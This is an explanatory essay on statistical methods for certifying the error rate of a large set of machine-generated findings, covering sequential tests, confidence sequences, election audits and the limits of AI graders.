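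None of these calculations accounts for the possibility that planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. People plant the errors they can think of, while the errors left in a machine's findings may look convincing. If checkers catch 90% of the planted errors but only 30% of the natural ones, the bound after 300 clean checks should be 3.3%, not 1.1%. Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) gives the example of measuring a test's sensitivity on hospital patients, who tend to be sicker than most infected people.

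Planting errors can also change what checkers look for. Airports in many countries project fake weapons into scans of real luggage to train and monitor screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method on students who searched a screen for a rare T or O. Adding trials with known targets, followed by feedback, helped the students find more. But when all the added targets were the same letter, the students improved only on that letter. Checkers who keep seeing planted sign errors may likewise get better at finding only sign errors, so their score on planted errors would overstate their catch rate for other mistakes.

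Real errors from the machine's earlier work make better test items. For example, a checker who had not heard about OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts could review the original versions. A collection of such errors is still biased towards those that somebody was able to find.

### Two checkers working separately

The overlap between two checkers' results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose both examine the same 300 findings without seeing each other's verdicts, and there are no false alarms. Checker A finds eight errors, checker B finds six, and four are on both lists. A caught four of the six errors that B found, which suggests that A catches two-thirds of errors. B caught four of A's eight, which suggests a catch rate of half. If A's eight errors are two-thirds of the total, the sample contains 12. Together the checkers found ten, so they probably missed two.

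If neither checker finds an error in the sample, the overlap between their findings gives no information about their catch rates. To measure those rates, the owner needs to plant errors or use a list with more errors.

It also requires that an error one checker misses is no harder than average for the other. Suppose half the errors are obvious, so that each checker catches 90% of them, and the other half are subtle, so that each catches 10%. Each checker's true catch rate is 50%. But both catch mostly obvious errors, so each catches 82% of the errors the other catches. If the owner took 82% as the catch rate, they would conclude that the two together catch 97% of errors, when they actually catch 59%.

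Checkers are likely to share some blind spots. In the data from Shi and colleagues, human groups' mistakes correlated at 0.41 with an AI model's, and Sonnet's mistakes correlated at 0.60 with Gemini's. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors and their misses correlate at 0.41, both will miss 18% of errors, twice the share that independent checkers would both miss.

Evidence is mixed on whether a second person helps find rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second person reduced the extra misses and another in which it did not. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the second study, in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms.

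Even with fully independent checkers, checking every finding twice lowers the bound less than checking twice as many findings once. If each checker catches half the errors, two checkers on 300 findings catch 75% between them, which gives a bound of about 1.3%. In the same 6,000 hours, single checks could cover 600 findings, for a bound of about 1.0%. Double checking makes more sense for a short list of critical findings, where there are no more items to sample, or for part of a sample, to estimate the catch rate.

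Two checkers are less likely to miss the same errors if they work in different ways. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a team of AI agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person working with them looked at whether the results made physical sense. The person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors in three experiments. For a mathematical finding, one expert could check the proof line by line while another tests the theorem on examples with known answers.

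## Stopping early and checking again after a failure

The guarantees so far assume that the owner draws one sample of a size fixed in advance and accepts the result. But an owner whose list fails because of a single error may think it fair to check a few more findings, and one whose first 250 checks are clean may want to skip the remaining 49, which would take 490 hours.

Stopping early is harmless if the remaining checks can't change the verdict. Under the rule that allows two errors in 630 checks, experts can stop at the third error because the list has already failed. If 5% of the list is wrong, they find the third error after about 60 checks on average. Other kinds of flexibility make a bad list more likely to pass.

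### How a second look raises the risk

Suppose the rule is 299 checks with no errors allowed, and the experts find one error. The owner remembers that 473 checks with one error allowed is an equally strict rule, so the experts check another 174 findings. They find no more errors and the list passes.

Each rule alone passes a list with a 1% error rate about 5% of the time, but together they pass it 7.6% of the time. The second look rescues samples with exactly one error in the first 299 checks and none in the next 174. The chance of this is 299 × 0.01 × 0.99^472, or 2.6%, which adds to the 5.0% from the first look. An owner who keeps going in the same way raises the risk further:

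| Look | Rule applied at this look | Chance that a 1% list has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No errors in 299 checks | 5.0% |
| 2 | One error in 473 | 7.6% |
| 3 | Two errors in 628 | 9.3% |
| 4 | Three errors in 773 | 10.7% |
| 5 | Four errors in 913 | 11.8% |

On an endless list, the chance would keep climbing towards 100%.

Spencer and Kevan de Lopez describe a commercial version of this. A company with 300 records can stop after 50 clean checks and claim that fewer than 5% are wrong, or continue to 103 clean checks and claim fewer than 2%. It can also stop at many points in between if some errors turn up. They calculate that if more than 5% of the records are wrong, the chance that the company will still claim a lower figure can be as high as nearly 10%. They accept this risk because a false claim does little harm in their scenario, and suggest fewer stopping points where it would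 do more.

Some statisticians deny that extra looks are a problem. Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes a school of thought in which conclusions depend only on the results, not on the stopping rule. The Bayesian calculations in an earlier section work this way. If lists vary as the prior assumes, at most 5% of the claims will be false, however often the owner looks. But a list with 1% of its findings wrong still passes more than 5% of the time, and a buyer who doubts the owner's prior has no other protection.

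The owner can keep the 5% guarantee by planning both samples together. One rule passes a list if the first 330 checks find no errors. Otherwise, checking continues to 547 checks in total, and the list passes if they find at most one error. This rule passes a list with 1% wrong 5.0% of the time overall, and requires 31 extra checks if the first sample is clean. It passes a list with 0.1% wrong 91% of the time, about as often as the fixed rule of 473 checks, but needs about 390 checks on average. Armitage reports that Dodge and Romig were working on this kind of double sampling in 1929.

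### Trying again until something passes

Suppose a list fails and the owner has the machine write all 10,000 findings again. The machine hasn't changed, so 1% of the new findings are wrong too. Experts check 299 of them, and the owner repeats the process until a sample contains no errors.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one 1% list passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 40% |
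| 20 | 64% |

The certificate for the list that finally passes would be accurate in every detail, since experts did check 299 random findings and found no errors, but it would mislead readers who did not know about the failed attempts. Drawing new samples from one unchanged list and ignoring the old ones has almost the same effect.

An owner who expects to need several attempts can divide the 5% risk among them in advance. For example, the first attempt could use half of it, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. These shares never add up to more than 5%, so the owner doesn't have to limit the number of attempts. With this split, the first four attempts require clean samples of 368, 437, 505 and 574 findings, and each further attempt requires about 69 more than the one before.

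The same arithmetic applies to choosing between models. Suppose ten models each write a list of findings, all with a 1% error rate, and experts check 299 findings from each. The chance that at least one sample has no errors is again 40%. The best of the ten samples contains 0.7 errors on average, which gives an estimated error rate of 0.24%, although the model that produced it is no better than the others.

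The owner could require 528 clean checks from every model, which keeps the total risk at 5%. It takes less work to choose the winner first and then draw a fresh sample of 299 from its list. The fresh sample gives the full guarantee no matter how the owner chose, so the samples used for choosing can be much smaller. With 50 checks per model, this takes 799 checks in total instead of 5,280.

### Wald's sequential test

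The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a decision after every check. It grew out of the testing of military equipment during the Second World War, and Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The owner chooses a good error rate and a bad one, here 0.1% and 1%, and accepts a 5% risk of a wrong decision at each rate.

The test keeps track of one number, the *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the results so far if 1% of the list is wrong, divided by their probability if 0.1% is wrong. *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a textbook chapter, gives the steps, which for these error rates are:

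1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each wrong finding, multiply the ratio by 10, which is 1% divided by 0.1%.
3. After each correct finding, multiply it by 0.991, which is 99% divided by 99.9%.
4. Pass the list if the ratio falls to 1/19 or below, and fail it if the ratio reaches 19. Otherwise, check another finding.

The number 19 is 95% divided by 5%. Experts don't need to do these multiplications during the check, because the owner can turn them into a table beforehand:

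| Errors found so far | List passes at check number | List fails if the latest error came by check number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 581 | never |
| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |
| 4 | 1,348 | 696 |

For example, suppose the first error comes at check 120. The ratio rises to 3.4, and the list will pass at check 581 if no more errors appear. A second error at check 150 would raise the ratio to 26, and the list would fail. If the second error came at check 400 instead, the ratio would be only 2.7, and the experts would continue towards check 837.

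Wald's test takes 326 checks if no error appears, 27 more than the fixed rule that allows no errors, but a good list no longer fails because of one unlucky error. The fixed rule with similar risks at both error rates takes 628 checks, while Wald's test averages about 415 on a list with 0.1% wrong and 250 on one with 1% wrong. According to Armitage, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same risks can average fewer checks at either of the two chosen error rates.

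Wald's thresholds are slightly approximate. An exact count shows that a long list with 1% wrong passes this test 5.1% of the time. Replacing 1/19 with 1/20 guarantees that such a list passes at most 5% of the time, and moves the earliest possible pass from check 326 to check 332. The textbook chapter also shows how to adjust the ratio for draws without replacement. With that adjustment, if the choice is between 10 and 100 wrong findings on the list of 10,000, a clean sample passes at check 321.

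The test takes longest when the error rate lies between the two chosen rates. Each error postpones the pass by about 255 checks, so a list with one error in every 255 findings, or 0.39%, can stay undecided for a long time. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) therefore limits the number of checks in advance. With the table above, the owner could stop at 837 checks and fail any list still undecided. A list with 0.1% of its findings wrong would still pass about 96% of the time.

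According to ISO, sequential plans can save up to 85% compared with a fixed sample, with the largest saving for very good batches. ISO recommends them only where checking an item is expensive relative to the overheads, as it is when each finding takes ten hours to check. It also forbids switching types of plan during an inspection, because a switch prompted by the results can drastically change the risks.

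When checks are slow, stopping early may mean that experts have to wait for one another's results. Working in parallel, 30 experts could check a fixed sample of 300 findings in 100 hours, but checking the findings one at a time would take 3,000 hours. Checking in groups of 30 avoids most of the delay, provided the owner counts results in the order the findings were drawn. Easy findings usually get finished first, so an owner who stops as soon as enough verdicts have arrived would be relying on a sample with too few hard ones.

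### Bounds that hold at every look

Wald's test gives a yes-or-no result about two error rates chosen in advance. An owner may prefer an upper bound that falls as the checks proceed, and the freedom to stop at any point. The exact bounds from earlier sections don't allow this, because each has its own 5% chance of being too low.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one after each check, with at least a 95% chance that all of them are correct. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, show how to construct one for a finite list:

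1. Before the draw, choose a prior that gives some probability to every possible number of wrong findings.
2. After each check, update these probabilities by the usual Bayesian calculation.
3. For each number, divide its prior probability by its updated one. If the result reaches 20, rule that number out.

This ratio, when computed for the true number of wrong findings, behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, never goes below zero, and on average stays the same from one draw to the next. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $20 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The method therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever ruling out the true number, however often the owner looks.

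With a prior worth one wrong finding and *b* correct ones, a clean sample of *n* rules out a given number of wrong findings when

(1 + *n*/*b*) × (chance of a clean sample with that many wrong) ≤ 0.05

The first factor is needed because the results can be checked at any time, so it is absent for a single fixed sample. It depends heavily on the prior. The table compares the uniform prior, where *b* is 1, with the "good record" prior from an earlier section, where *b* is 300.

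| Clean checks out of 10,000 findings | Most wrong findings, fixed sample | Valid at every look, *b* = 300 | Valid at every look, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 293 | 321 | 729 |
| 300 | 97 | 120 | 281 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 42 | 93 |

To show that at most 1% of the 10,000 findings are wrong, a fixed sample needs 291 clean checks. The bound that is valid at every look allows stopping at any point, but it needs 367 clean checks with the *b* = 300 prior, which adds 76 checks and 760 hours of expert time. With the uniform prior it needs 923, which adds 632 checks and 6,320 hours.

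The choice of prior is much less risky here than in an ordinary Bayesian bound, where a developer could halve the bound by choosing a favourable one. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the 95% guarantee holds for any prior that gives every number some probability, as long as the owner chooses it without seeing the data. A bad choice makes the bounds wider, so the owner needs more checks. They suggest the uniform prior for an owner with no idea of the truth, but one who expects few errors has good reason to choose a prior that favours low error rates.

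The owner may also keep the lowest bound reached so far, even if errors turn up later. All the bounds hold at once with at least 95% probability, so the lowest one does too.

Later work extends the method to other measurements. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) uses a general way of adapting such bounds to draws without replacement. After each draw, the method calculates what the remaining items would have to average if the hypothesis about the whole list were true. The paper mentions vote counting as an application, where a tighter bound lets auditors stop sooner.

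### How election audits use these methods

Election officials have used sequential checking for years. In a *risk-limiting audit*, people examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. *RiLACS* (2021) treats these audits as sequential tests and bases them on confidence sequences.

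In November 2026, Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind, which included a Senate race won by 12 percentage points. Texas officials say 16 states already use the method (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). One critic objected that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a full hand count with records of who had handled the ballots. The objection to the small sample is weak, but the records matter. Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* that without good evidence that the ballots are intact, an audit may be "mere theater".

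They describe a type of audit that compares individual ballots with the machine's record:

1. The officials fix the machine's reading of every ballot before the draw and confirm that the readings add up to a result with the same winner.
2. They draw ballots at random, using a seed generated in public.
3. People read each drawn ballot and compare it with the machine's reading.
4. If the readings agree well enough, the audit stops. Otherwise people examine more ballots, and a full hand count replaces the reported result if it comes to that.

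For a risk limit of 10%, the audit can stop after 4.8/*m* ballots if every reading matches, where *m* is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. The sample must grow by 1.4/*m* ballots if the machine missed a vote for a losing candidate, and by 7/*m* if it gave the winner a vote that belonged to a losing candidate.

Merced County in California audited two city contests this way in November 2011. The closer contest, for mayor, had 7,120 ballots. The county's voting system could not report how it had read each ballot, so a doctoral student wrote software to read scanned images of the ballots. The software found the same winner, with a lead of 192 votes, or 2.70% of the ballots. The minimum sample was 4.8/0.027, or 178 ballots. The auditors chose 198 to allow for one small misreading in each direction. Four people each contributed two digits to the seed for the random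 selection. All 198 ballots matched the software's reading, and the audit stopped.

An audit needs fewer checks when the margin is wide, because more ballots would have to be wrong to change the winner. One misread ballot can inflate the lead by at most two votes, so erasing a lead of 192 takes at least 96 misread ballots, or 1.35% of the total. The tolerable error rate is therefore half of *m*. For 90% confidence, the rule of three uses 2.3 instead of 3, so ruling out an error rate of 1.35% takes 2.3/0.0135, or about 170 clean checks. The audit's minimum of 178 is slightly higher because its formula also has to work if auditors find misreadings and continue.

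Lindeman and Stark also describe a simpler audit that needs only the name of the reported winner. People read random ballots and apply a version of Wald's test to the votes. This takes far more ballots when the race is close:

| Winner's share of the vote | Lead | Ballots expected without machine readings | Ballots needed if all machine readings match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10% | 480 | 48 |
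| 52% | 4% | 3,860 | 120 |

Checking whole batches of ballots can take even more work. Stark (2023) reports that Georgia's 2022 audit counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, while a method based on individual cards would have needed about 1,300.

Spot-checking also takes little work when only a high error rate would change the decision. If the owner would publish the list as long as no more than 10% of it is wrong, 29 checks with no errors are enough at 95% confidence.

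### What to do after a failure

An election audit that doesn't find enough evidence for the reported result ends in a full hand count, so officials cannot keep drawing new samples until one confirms it. The owner of 10,000 findings may not have the 100,000 hours needed to check them all. A second spot-check is then reasonable, provided the list has changed since the first.

The owner should first correct the errors found in the sample and any others on the list with the same cause. Another option is to narrow the list. If all the errors were in topology, the owner could remove all 2,000 topology findings and seek a certificate for the other 8,000. The owner then draws a new sample by the same public procedure as before. The failed sample can guide the changes because the new sample tests the revised list.

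Experts can't just recheck the same 299 findings, because they have already repaired every error they found there. They should draw the new sample from the remaining findings. If the owner planned for several attempts from the start, the second one needs 437 clean checks. If the first attempt used the ordinary rule of 299 checks, it used up the whole 5% risk. A second attempt under the same rule raises the total risk to nearly 10% if the repairs achieved nothing, and the certificate should state this.

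If the list hasn't changed, the errors already found still count. The owner can continue the original sample only if the plan was sequential from the start. Otherwise the failed result stands until the owner repairs the list or checks all of it.

A public record should include every attempt, with the list's fingerprint, the seed, the sample size, the errors found and any changes made since the last attempt. Publishing each fingerprint before drawing the sample also makes it harder to hide a failed attempt.

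The description of the repairs can matter as much to a buyer as the final sample. Suppose 1% of the failed list was wrong, and the repairs either reduced this to 0.1% or did nothing. If a buyer initially gives the repairs a 50% chance of having worked, 299 clean checks raise that to 94%. If the buyer starts at 10%, perhaps because the owner only ran the machine again, the same checks raise it to 62%.

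## Using AI graders to reduce the number of human checks

An *AI grader* is a model that judges whether another model's output is correct. It could read all 10,000 findings for far less than the experts would cost. But a grader flags some correct findings and passes some wrong ones, so the number it flags is a poor estimate of the number that are wrong. The owner still needs human checks to measure the grader's mistakes, though perhaps fewer than before. The calculations below again assume that experts recognise every error they examine.

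### Correcting the grader's count

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine many cheap machine judgements with a few reliable human ones. For a list of findings it works like this:

1. The grader judges every finding on the list.
2. Experts check a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. The owner measures how far the grader's count is off in the sample and corrects the count for the whole list by that amount.

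As a formula,

estimated error rate = *F* − (*f* − *y*)

where *F* is the share of the whole list that the grader flags, *f* is the share of the sample that it flags, and *y* is the share of the sample that experts find wrong. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

Suppose the grader flags 800 of the 10,000 findings, so *F* is 8%, and experts check 300 at random:

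| | Experts say wrong | Experts say correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 268 | 270 |
| Total | 26 | 274 | 300 |

The grader flagged 10% of the sample and the experts found 8.7% of it wrong, so the grader's rate was 1.3 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the 8% that the grader flagged across all findings gives an estimated error rate of 6.7%. The experts' results alone would give 8.7%, which is probably too high because the sample happened to contain 30 flagged findings, when a typical sample would contain 24.

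The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*v*/*n*), where *v* is the variance of the differences between the two verdicts. A false alarm counts as 1, a missed error as −1 and an agreement as 0. Here the margin is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the experts' results alone. Experts working without the grader would need about 900 checks to match it, so the grader saves 6,000 hours of work. (The original formula has a second term for the uncertainty in *F*, which disappears when the grader has judged every finding on a fixed list.)

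This margin relies on the bell curve, so it fails when disagreements are very rare. If experts agreed with the grader on all 300 findings, the formula would give an error rate of exactly 8% with no margin. The exact method from earlier sections still works in that case, and it shows that the grader is wrong about at most 97 findings on the list, so at most 897 findings are wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide versions of their method that don't need the bell curve.

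### When the correction saves checks

The correction helps only if the grader and the experts disagree less often than errors occur. In the example, they disagreed on 8 findings, while 26 findings were wrong. If only 1% of a list is wrong, a grader that gives the right verdict 98% of the time makes about two mistakes for every real error. The corrected estimate is then less precise than one from the human checks alone.

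*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the grader. The estimate becomes *y* − *λ* × (*f* − *F*), where *λ* is a weight. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. For a grader that only says "right" or "wrong", the best weight is the share of flagged findings that are wrong minus the share of unflagged findings that are wrong.

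This amounts to estimating the number of wrong findings in each group separately. In the example, 80% of the flagged findings in the sample were wrong, which suggests 640 wrong findings among the 800. Two of the 270 sampled unflagged findings were wrong, which suggests 68 among the 9,200. The estimated total is 708, or 7.1%, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points.

With the best weight, the number of human checks needed for a given precision is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. The table applies this to graders that catch 90% of errors.

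| Correct findings that the grader flags | Checks that match 1,000 without a grader, if 10% of the list is wrong | The same, if 1% is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 120 | 190 |
| 1% | 200 | 580 |
| 5% | 440 | 870 |

A grader with a 5% false-alarm rate is quite useful on a list with many wrong findings but nearly useless on one with few. If 100 of 10,000 findings are wrong, for example, the grader flags 90 of them along with 495 correct findings.

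### The factor-of-two limit

How far an AI grader can reduce the number of human checks depends on how accurate it is relative to the model it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it judges.

To see why, suppose 100 of the 10,000 findings in the running example are wrong, so the machine is right 99% of the time. A grader that is also right 99% of the time gives 100 wrong verdicts. At best, it catches every error and all 100 wrong verdicts are false alarms. It then narrows the search from 10,000 findings to 200, but only half of those are wrong. By the formula above, 505 human checks would then give the same precision as 1,000 without the grader. If half the grader's wrong verdicts are missed errors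 instead, it takes 755 checks.

The proof assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that the estimate is correct on average, and that people label a random sample chosen without regard to the grader's verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove a slightly weaker limit for graders that give a score instead of a yes or no.

A grader can beat the limit by being more accurate than the machine, which is possible if checking a finding is easier than producing it. On the list where 1% of findings are wrong, the grader in the first row of the table gives the right verdict 99.8% of the time and cuts the number of human checks by a factor of five. But the better the machine, the more accurate the grader has to be. In experiments on two standard tests of language models, Dorner and colleagues found that graders cut the number of checks by more than a factor of two only when the best models of the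 time judged much weaker ones.

A high rate of agreement with people is weak evidence that an AI grader's estimate of the error rate is accurate. A grader that is right 90% of the time can still put the error rate ten percentage points too high or too low if all its mistakes go in the same direction.

Tests with newer models have been even less encouraging. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had each of eight models judge the other seven's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs. The grader reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs on a text-based test, and in none on a test with images. The largest reduction was about 31%, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as using no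 grader.

This poor result is partly due to Choi and colleagues' method, which uses human labels only to measure the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate, and then applies the Rogan-Gladen correction described earlier. The weighted method also uses the labels as direct evidence about the error rate, so a bad grader does little harm. It still carries some risk, because with few labels the estimate of the best weight is uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), like Choi and colleagues' method, builds the grader's two error rates into the estimate, and can let them differ between parts of the list.

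The cost of running the grader hardly matters for the 10,000 findings. In the six successful pairs, using the grader saved money once the price of a human label passed a break-even point, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. Ten hours of an expert's time costs far more than that.

### Checking everything the grader flags

Many owners would use a grader more directly. Experts would check every flagged finding, correct the wrong ones, and then check a random sample of the rest. Suppose experts check all 800 flagged findings and then find no errors in 300 random checks of the other 9,200. At 95% confidence, at most 89 wrong findings remain on the list, compared with a limit of 97 from 300 clean checks without a grader.

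The limit falls only by about 8%, the share of the list that experts checked in full. A clean sample of 300 shows that roughly 1% or less of the sampled part is wrong, and that part still contains 9,200 findings. The calculation does not take the grader's skill into account, so the limit would also be 89 if the 800 findings had been picked at random.

A good grader makes a clean sample much more likely. The table shows the case where 100 findings are wrong at the start and the grader flags 90 of them.

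| | No grader | Flagged findings checked first |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks, including the sample of 300 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Wrong findings left before the sample | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that the sample is clean | 4.7% | 72% |
| Most wrong findings left after a clean sample | 97 | 89 |

The list is now ten times better, but the certificate reflects little of the improvement. The same is true for stricter claims. Ruling out ten or more wrong findings takes 2,381 clean checks of the unflagged part plus the 800 checks of flagged findings, or 3,181 in total, compared with 2,588 clean checks when sampling from the whole list.

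To get a much lower limit, the owner would have to show that the grader catches nearly all the errors on this particular list. Suppose experts confirm 45 errors among the 800 flagged findings. If the grader catches 90% of errors, it has missed about five. But the clean sample is consistent with up to 89 missed errors, so the grader may have caught only 45 of 134, or 34%.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so catching them may not prove that the grader catches natural errors. To show with 95% confidence that the grader catches at least 90% of natural errors, the owner must find 29 of them through random checks, and the grader must have flagged all 29. If 1% of a long list is wrong, this takes about 2,900 random checks, which is nearly all the work the grader was supposed to save.

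Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study filters that pass some items on for review and leave out the rest. They prove that, for any such filter, no procedure that checks only the selected items can put a useful limit on what the filter missed. Two lists can have identical flagged findings while one has no errors elsewhere and the other has thousands, and checking the flagged findings would give the same results for both.

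They also prove a minimum for the number of checks needed outside the selected items. Ruling out *m* missed items among *N*₀ excluded ones takes a number of checks proportional to *N*₀/*m*, even if the auditor can choose each check based on earlier results and checks of selected items don't count toward the total. A simple random sample of the excluded items achieves this rate. With 9,200 unflagged findings and *m* = 90, *N*₀/*m* is about 102, so the rule of three gives roughly 300 checks.

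Their guarantees hold only if the owner chooses the filter before seeing the sample's results. An owner who uses errors from the sample to improve the grader needs a fresh sample to certify the new remainder, just as they would after repairing a list.

### How lawyers sample discarded documents

Lawyers have used this combination of sorting and sampling for over a decade. In American lawsuits, each side has to find the relevant documents it holds, sometimes among millions, and give them to the other side. Software predicts which documents are relevant, and lawyers concentrate on those. They may then run an *elusion test*, which means checking a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed.

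Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, list court disputes about such tests. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), the parties disagreed over whether the defendant had to run an elusion test at the end of its review even if the plaintiff had not first pointed to gaps. In *Deal Genius v. O2Cool* (2023), a new search term applied to the discarded documents cast doubt on the elusion test's reliability. As with the 50 findings about drug doses, a small random sample can miss a narrow group that one well-chosen search would find.

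Courts have not settled on a required standard. In litigation against Uber in 2024, a court ordered the company to disclose its *recall*, the share of relevant documents that the review found, but did not set a minimum.

Elusion tests tend to work better for lawyers than for the owner of the findings, because relevant documents are usually more common than errors. In one case that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, a company collected 322,524 documents and handed over about 24,000. Suppose all of these were relevant and 300 random checks of the other documents had found no relevant ones. Up to about 2,960 relevant documents could be missing, but recall would be at least 89%. For the findings, the same number of clean checks could only show that the grader had caught at least 34% of the errors, because experts had confirmed only 45 errors.

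### Checking suspicious findings more often

An owner who wants to estimate the error rate can sample suspicious findings at a higher rate and correct for this afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at the image-sharing company Pinterest to estimate what share of all views goes to content that breaks the company's rules.

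Each item gets a weight based on its number of views and on a risk score from a separate model:

weight = views^*ν* × (score^*γ* + *ε*)

The company tunes the exponents *ν* and *γ*. If both are zero, every item has the same chance of selection. The small constant *ε* keeps items with very low scores in the draw. The system draws each item with a probability proportional to its weight and divides the item's result by that probability, so an item that was ten times as likely to be drawn as another counts a tenth as much. Because of this correction, a bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

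Over a year of daily use, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. For the 10,000 findings, suppose the owner makes each of the 800 flagged findings ten times as likely to be drawn as an unflagged one. If 90 of the 100 wrong findings are flagged, 300 draws contain about 16 errors on average instead of 3, and the typical error of the estimate falls from 0.57 to 0.32 percentage points. Reaching 0.32 without the grader would take about 940 checks, so the grader cuts the number of checks to about a third, even though it is less accurate than the machine. The factor-of-two limit does not apply because the grader influences which findings people check.

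The same weights weaken a certificate. Nearly half the draws now go to flagged findings, but the upper bound must hold even if every error is unflagged. After 300 clean draws, up to 170 findings could be wrong, compared with 97 for a uniform sample. An owner should therefore decide in advance whether the goal is a good estimate or a low upper bound.

Very uneven weights can also make the estimate less precise, because one unflagged error then counts as much as ten flagged ones. Pinterest monitors this with an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision.

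Pinterest also uses a language model to label its samples, which makes it affordable to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day. People check a random subset of the labels, and in internal tests the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of that of human reviewers. But the company normally publishes the estimate without correcting for the model's mistakes, so its 95% intervals account only for random sampling error. If 0.5% of views were violations and the model wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless ones, the reported rate would be roughly double the true one, however large the sample. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that labeling quality often causes more of the day-to-day variation than sampling does.

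A model's own confidence can also guide the checks. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to rate its confidence in its answers to 8,000 questions, and grouped the answers by confidence. They then simulated human checks of 200 answers, repeating each simulation 5,000 times. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when each group got checks in proportion to its size.

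Most of that gain comes from avoiding a bad allocation. A plain random sample of 200 answers would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, and would need about 250 answers to reach 2.46, so grouping by confidence saves about a fifth of the checks. Grouping helps even though most of the models were overconfident, because the groups only have to differ in accuracy and the owner never treats a stated confidence of 90% as a 90% chance of being right.

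### What automatic checks let through

An audit of programs for simulating electricity grids showed what checking only suspicious items would have missed. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026), language models wrote the programs, and an automatic check accepted a program if its final number matched the known answer. The engineers then examined 610 accepted outputs to see whether each program had performed the requested analysis.

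Five further automatic checks flagged 332 of the 610 programs, and two engineers independently reviewed each flagged program. The team also examined the 278 unflagged programs and found that 14 (about 5%) were wrong, which reviewing only the flagged ones would not have revealed. Excluding tasks with ambiguous instructions, the automatic checks caught 129 of 143 wrong programs (90%), but only 43% of their flags were correct.

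The original check was much weaker. Wu and colleagues estimate that 18.5% of the programs it accepted from open-weight models using the full method reached the right number through the wrong analysis, such as using the wrong network or leaving out a requested change. Requiring the numbers to match ten times more closely would have rejected about 40% of these programs and fewer than 2% of the sound ones.

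*OceanCoder* (2026) reports a similar audit of 100 programs for ocean engineering, 52 of which were invalid. A check that tested only whether a program ran to the end passed 22 of the 52, so 31% of the programs it passed were invalid. Another check, which compared outputs with expected outputs, wrongly rejected 13 of the 48 valid programs, ten of them only because labels differed. Simple adjustments removed all 13 false rejections.

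### A grader that caught 99% of planted errors

Between January and April 2026, an economics project at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, far more than its researchers could review by hand. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, therefore tested how well AI graders detect errors in such papers. They defined categories of research errors and measured the share of errors each grader caught, which they call *detection recall*.

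Early in 2025, the best graders found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 they found five in six, and in July a model called Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

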